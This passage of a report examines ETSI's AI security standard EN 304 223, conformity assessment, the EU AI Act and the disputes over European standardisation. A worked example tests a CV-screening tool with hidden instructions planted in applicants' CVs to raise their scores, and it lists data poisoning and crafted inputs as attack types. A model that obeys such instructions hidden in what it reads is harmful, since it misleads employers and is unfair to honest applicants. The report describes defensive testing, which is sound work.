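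There is a good case for flexibility, though. The guide's examples range from a small shop's chatbot to a company building a model that handles text, audio and images, and a single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The NCSC also wanted "reasonable/proportionate requirements" that the AI industry would support. Attacks also change faster than European Standards do. For example, a list of compulsory defences based on ETSI's 2021 mitigation report would not have covered prompt injection.

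These arguments are stronger against prescribing particular defences than against setting thresholds in general. ETSI could have required each firm to set its own threshold and explain it. Until ETSI requires this, a buyer can write a threshold into the contract, such as the maximum share of test CVs that may benefit from a hidden instruction.

### Methods for checking conformity

ETSI dealt with a similar problem with EN 303 645, its baseline for internet-connected consumer devices, which also sets outcomes and lets manufacturers choose the measures. A separate specification, TS 103 701, gives assessors a method for checking products against that baseline. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has said this method makes test results comparable.

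The method may not transfer easily to AI. A tester can find out whether a device has an easily guessed password by trying a few, but much of EN 304 223 concerns staff training, records and plans, so assessors will probably have to rely more on documents and interviews.

The AI counterpart is TS 104 216, which EN 304 223 cites as guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. ETSI does not appear to have published it since, so its method is unknown. ETSI put the verification of conformity outside the scope of the implementation guide, but firms can use the guide to plan tests.

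For now, two assessors could examine Larkfield in different ways and reach different verdicts. An employer who wants more than a claim of compliance should ask for a list of all 72 provisions with the evidence for each, Larkfield's reasons for skipping any, and the name of whoever checked them.

ETSI's testing committee, TC MTS, has published a more general method. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, applies to requirements from any source, including laws, standards and company policies. When it came out, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. Larkfield could apply the method to hidden instructions as follows, with invented figures:

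1. **Scoping.** Larkfield compiles the requirements that apply to its tool, including 5.1.2-2 on withstanding attacks. If requirements conflict, the law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy.
2. **Operationalisation.** Larkfield turns each requirement into something it can measure. It takes 500 CVs and makes a second version of each with a hidden instruction. The metric is the share of CVs whose score rises by more than 5 points out of 100. Larkfield sets a limit of 1% and must justify it by the tool's intended use and context.
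3. **Gathering evidence.** Software runs the test every night and whenever Larkfield deploys a new model.
4. **Analysis.** The software compares the result with the limit. One night 4 of the 500 CVs gain, which is 0.8% and a pass. After the next retraining 11 gain, which is 2.2% and a failure.
5. **Reporting.** A report links each result to the requirement and the underlying evidence. The pass supports a conformity status, which Larkfield has to revoke or adjust after the failure.
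6. **Follow-up.** Larkfield corrects the problem, and the next round of tests shows whether the correction worked.

Larkfield passed with 4 failures in 500 CVs, but the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%, so the test has not shown that it is below 1%. ETSI requires firms to identify sources of uncertainty in their measurements, but only recommends that they quantify or otherwise document the variability. Larkfield might also end up tuning its filter to the same 500 CVs, while real applicants keep inventing new tricks.

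The result also depends on who reviews it. In a self-assessment, Larkfield sets the limit, runs the test and records its own status. In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the report and evidence and reaches its own conclusion. It can also verify Larkfield's choice of requirements and metrics. For certification, an accredited body audits the results and can issue or revoke a certificate. ETSI suggests that the body could do this automatically from live data, as a "living certificate".

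In all three cases, most of the evidence comes from Larkfield's own systems. An outside assessor would learn more by occasionally submitting test CVs that Larkfield has never seen. Automated checks also work for only some of the baseline. Software can compare hashes and count successful injections, but it is poorly suited to assessing whether staff understood their training or whether an incident plan would work.

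### Evidence of use and effect

The national editions are weak evidence of adoption because the standards bodies had to publish them. The AI Standards Hub, a British project that held a consultation session during the vote, expected organisations to cite the standard in procurement, supplier requirements and internal policies. According to techUK, DSIT was trying to spread the standard's use across industry in January 2026.

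There appear to be no published figures on how many organisations follow EN 304 223, no reports of certificates issued against it, and no measurements of its effect on security. The British government told Parliament that the Code and the global standard together would help reduce the number and impact of successful cyber attacks. To test this, researchers would need incident figures from firms before and after they adopted the baseline, and ideally from similar firms that did not adopt it.

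## What following ETSI's standards proves under the AI Act

Following EN 304 223 does not give Larkfield a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, because the Commission has neither requested the standard for the Act nor cited it in the Official Journal. Larkfield can still use the standard as evidence, but it has to explain why its measures meet the Act's requirements.

### What Larkfield can claim

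The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, so Larkfield is the provider of a high-risk system. Its duties include managing risks, controlling the quality of its data, keeping logs and making human oversight possible. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires a system to resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. It names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

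Larkfield's records for the baseline are relevant to all these. For example, its tests of recruiters' corrections address poisoned data, and its planted CVs address crafted inputs. But Article 15 requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. An authority could accept every record and still conclude that the filter lets through too many hidden instructions for a tool that influences who gets a job.

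| Claim | Can Larkfield make it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Our tool follows EN 304 223" | Yes, with evidence for each provision | Anyone may apply a voluntary standard |
| "We used EN 304 223 to help meet Article 15" | Yes, if it explains how each measure helps | The Act lets providers rely on other standards as evidence |
| "Our tool is presumed to meet Article 15" | No | The standard has neither a request nor a citation under the Act |
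| "Our tool complies with the AI Act because it follows EN 304 223" | No | The baseline covers security, which is only part of the Act |

The Act does not require an outside body to assess recruitment tools, so Larkfield carries out the conformity assessment itself. It must also write technical documentation. A provider that has applied no harmonised standards has to describe there in detail how it meets the Act's requirements and list the other relevant standards it used, including EN 304 223.

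A presumption of conformity would mainly shift the burden of proof. When a provider follows a cited standard, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Without the presumption, Larkfield has to prove conformity itself.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

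### The standards that can give a presumption

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21, the joint committee they set up in June 2021, is writing them. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 JTC 21 projects in November 2025, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. More than 1,000 experts take part in the committee's work.

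The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the most important one for Larkfield's security work. It would cover the part of Article 15 for which Larkfield now relies on ETSI's baseline.

JTC 21's work is running late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which they did not name. A draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the final vote, and JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. Firms may therefore have to work with a first edition that has known faults.

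In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had not cited the standards because they were still in development. The Commission has decided to use its own staff instead of outside consultants to review the finished standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, partly to find out whether they had the expertise.

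If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard, it will have an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. Larkfield can compare that annex with its evidence for EN 304 223 to see what is missing. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption.

International standards are no substitute. The main source is SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly. Hennessy and Mügge count 82 AI standards published or in development there, about 20 of which overlap with JTC 21's programme. CEN and CENELEC can adopt such texts under long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC. However, the Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, did not match the quality management system that the Act requires. It requested a new standard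 instead, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption either.

ETSI has a weaker position than SC 42 here. EU law counts only standards from ISO, IEC and the ITU as international, a definition that ETSI calls "quite restrictive" in TR 104 065, its comparison of its work with the Act. An ETSI standard remains European in EU law even if companies worldwide use it. SC 42's members are national bodies, so a company that wants to promote ETSI's approach there must work through its own.

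### Why the request left ETSI out

The Commission sent its May 2023 request for AI standards only to CEN and CENELEC. It sent an amended request to the same two organisations in 2025.

The Commission had publicly criticised ETSI the year before the first request. In a passage quoted by Hennessy and Mügge, it objected to "uneven voting power" for certain corporate interests, "in particular in ETSI". It added that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing the whole community of stakeholders. Regulation 2022/2480, adopted that December, reserved the key decisions on standards requested by the Commission for the national standards bodies of EU and EEA countries.

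That criticism concerned ETSI's voting rules in general. The Commission does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving ETSI out of the AI request, so any other explanation is an inference. Hennessy and Mügge link the 2022 amendment to fears about foreign and multinational influence in a harsher geopolitical climate, and the same fears may have shaped the AI request. The reasons may also have been practical, since JTC 21 had already existed for nearly two years when the Commission first made the request, and ETSI did not add its new voting procedures to its rulebook until December 2023. That delay cannot explain why the 2025 request also left ETSI out, although by then changing organisations would have disrupted work that was already late.

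One argument for excluding ETSI is that its experience covers only part of what the Commission requested. Hennessy and Mügge count 56 ETSI standards on AI, published or in development, and most concern telecommunications, networks and cybersecurity. The request also covers subjects such as human oversight and data quality, which can affect fundamental rights, and JTC 21 focuses more on ethics and governance than ETSI does.

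The concern about corporate influence also has some basis. *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence* (Mueck, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) presented ETSI's plans for supporting the Act. Six of the paper's eleven authors worked for the European arms of Intel, Huawei, NEC and John Deere, all headquartered outside Europe. This shows who had the time to do the work, but not that they pursued anything other than good standards.

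Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, welcomed the Commission's early start but was "highly concerned" that it had excluded ETSI. It expected very negative consequences for a major part of European industry and its adoption of AI. Bitkom's brief statement does not explain what would cause this harm, but the most plausible cause is the loss of ETSI's expertise in attacks on AI.

Leaving ETSI out has not kept large technology companies away either. They take part in JTC 21 through the national bodies, and campaigners accuse them of dominating it. If ETSI had been included, companies could have helped draft the AI standards there too, but the 2022 amendment would have prevented them from voting on the standards. The case for excluding ETSI is weakest for the cybersecurity standard, where it had the most expertise.

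Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy use of the EU's powers over standards bodies could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Those powers include funding, and ETSI's funding from the Commission and the EFTA countries fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the cut, so it is weak evidence of a campaign against ETSI.

### How ETSI describes its own role

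ETSI's expectations shrank over about two years. In February 2023, Mueck and colleagues expected all three European standardisation organisations to support the Act, including with harmonised standards. They listed ETSI's planned work on human oversight, robustness and testing, and invited companies to join ETSI if they wanted to influence the Act's technical requirements. In May 2023 the Commission sent its request to the other two organisations, but ETSI still named the Act as a possible subject for TC SAI that October.

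By May 2025, ETSI was describing its role as a supporting one. According to TR 104 065, TC SAI had created no work items for the request, and the comparison was its only work item specifically about the Act. An agreement allows ETSI to nominate experts to attend related JTC 21 meetings, and JTC 21 can send experts to ETSI. ETSI also points out that JTC 21 can cite ETSI documents, which is the most direct way for part of EN 304 223 to gain legal weight. If JTC 21's cybersecurity standard required firms to follow a particular clause of EN 304 223, and the Commission cited that standard, the clause would count as part of the harmonised standard.

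A supplier could easily quote TR 104 065 out of context. In it, ETSI writes that Article 15 "may be met" by TC SAI's reports and specifications, and gives the mitigation report as an example. But the mitigation report contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it, and choosing defences from it doesn't show that they work. ETSI is more cautious in the notice at the front of TR 104 065, where it gives no warranty that the document conforms to any law.

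ETSI's advice on logs can differ from what the Act requires. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. TS 104 224, ETSI's specification on explaining AI decisions, warns that recording every decision in detail could overload a system, and aims instead to make the reasons for a decision clear. ETSI presents this as a balance between accountability and keeping the system working. Larkfield scores CVs one at a time and can easily store a record of each, so it has no good reason to keep less.

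### The Cyber Resilience Act and certification

ETSI has a much larger role under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The Commission addressed its request for standards under that Act to all three organisations, and ETSI submitted 17 standards for approval in August 2026. The Commission is therefore willing to rely on ETSI for cybersecurity standards when the national bodies make the decisions, which makes it harder to attribute the AI request to a general distrust of ETSI.

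A high-risk AI system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 through that law. The provider must fulfil the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and show in the EU declaration of conformity that the system reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. ETSI's 17 standards are unlikely to help Larkfield much, since they cover particular types of product, such as browsers and password managers. A tool offered purely as an online service may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

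Certification is another possible route. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, prepares certification schemes that the Commission can adopt. Once the Commission has cited a scheme, the AI Act presumes that a system certified under it meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. A scheme can base its evaluations on European Standards, so a future scheme for AI could give EN 304 223 a legal role that it lacks today, although ENISA would probably need a more precise method of assessment first.

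### The disputes of 2026

The dispute over the Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act is partly about ENISA's role. The revision would exclude designated high-risk suppliers from standards work and let ENISA draft technical specifications itself. Supporters can argue that a company the EU considers a security risk should not help write its security rules, and that an agency can fill gaps faster than a committee that needs consensus.

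The exclusion could affect ETSI more than CEN or CENELEC, because companies join ETSI directly. Huawei helped found ETSI's AI security group, and in 2023 the Commission described Huawei and ZTE as riskier than other 5G suppliers. ETSI would lose some expertise if it had to exclude such members. ETSI also says its global membership is why companies elsewhere use its standards, so it might find it harder to persuade them.

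ETSI (2025) had already argued against a similar shortcut when it responded to the Commission's plans to revise the Standardisation Regulation, warning that common specifications could become a "parallel and less accountable standardisation track". It did want more technical experts from EU agencies, including on cybersecurity, to take part in its committees. The disagreement is therefore about whether ENISA should advise the people who write standards or write separate specifications itself.

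The second dispute concerns the Standardisation Regulation, the law that recognises ETSI. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Regulation to replace it, after a review meant to make standard-setting faster and more accessible. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology.

In its 2025 response, ETSI had asked the Commission to assign requests according to each organisation's expertise and to consult ETSI before drafting them. It opposed recognising a fourth standardisation organisation because it thought this would create overlap and be hard for small firms and civil society groups to follow. ETSI also wanted the Commission to use Technical Specifications more when harmonised standards are unavailable. These specifications are quicker, partly because they avoid what ETSI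 called a "stringent and unpredictable" compliance assessment.

The request about expertise is reasonable, and it would have given ETSI a good case for writing the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. The proposal on specifications is riskier, because a Technical Specification needs only its own committee's approval. If a specification gave a presumption of conformity without the Commission's checks, companies could regain much of the influence that the 2022 amendment took away.

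Neither proposal binds ETSI unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. Regulation 2022/2480 already does.

The third dispute is about secrecy at JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, and that the public should therefore know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the meeting minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

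The Commission replied that private organisations are responsible for drafting, and that it monitors them but does not control them. Seven of its officials were registered as observers at JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC had to report to it every six months, including on how they involved small firms and civil society. Although the Commission says it monitors the work closely, it had told the campaigners in an earlier reply that the department responsible did not directly receive agendas or minutes and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

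The law on public access to minutes and lists of participants is unsettled. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court did not decide whether the same applies to these other documents.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more open. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and the inquiry concerned the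 Commission's oversight of CEN and CENELEC, so the outcome places no duty on ETSI. If the Commission responded with openness rules for all requested standards, including those for the Cyber Resilience Act, the rules would affect ETSI. ETSI already publishes its finished standards free of charge and makes its meeting calendar public, but only members and official counsellors have access to its meetings and working documents.
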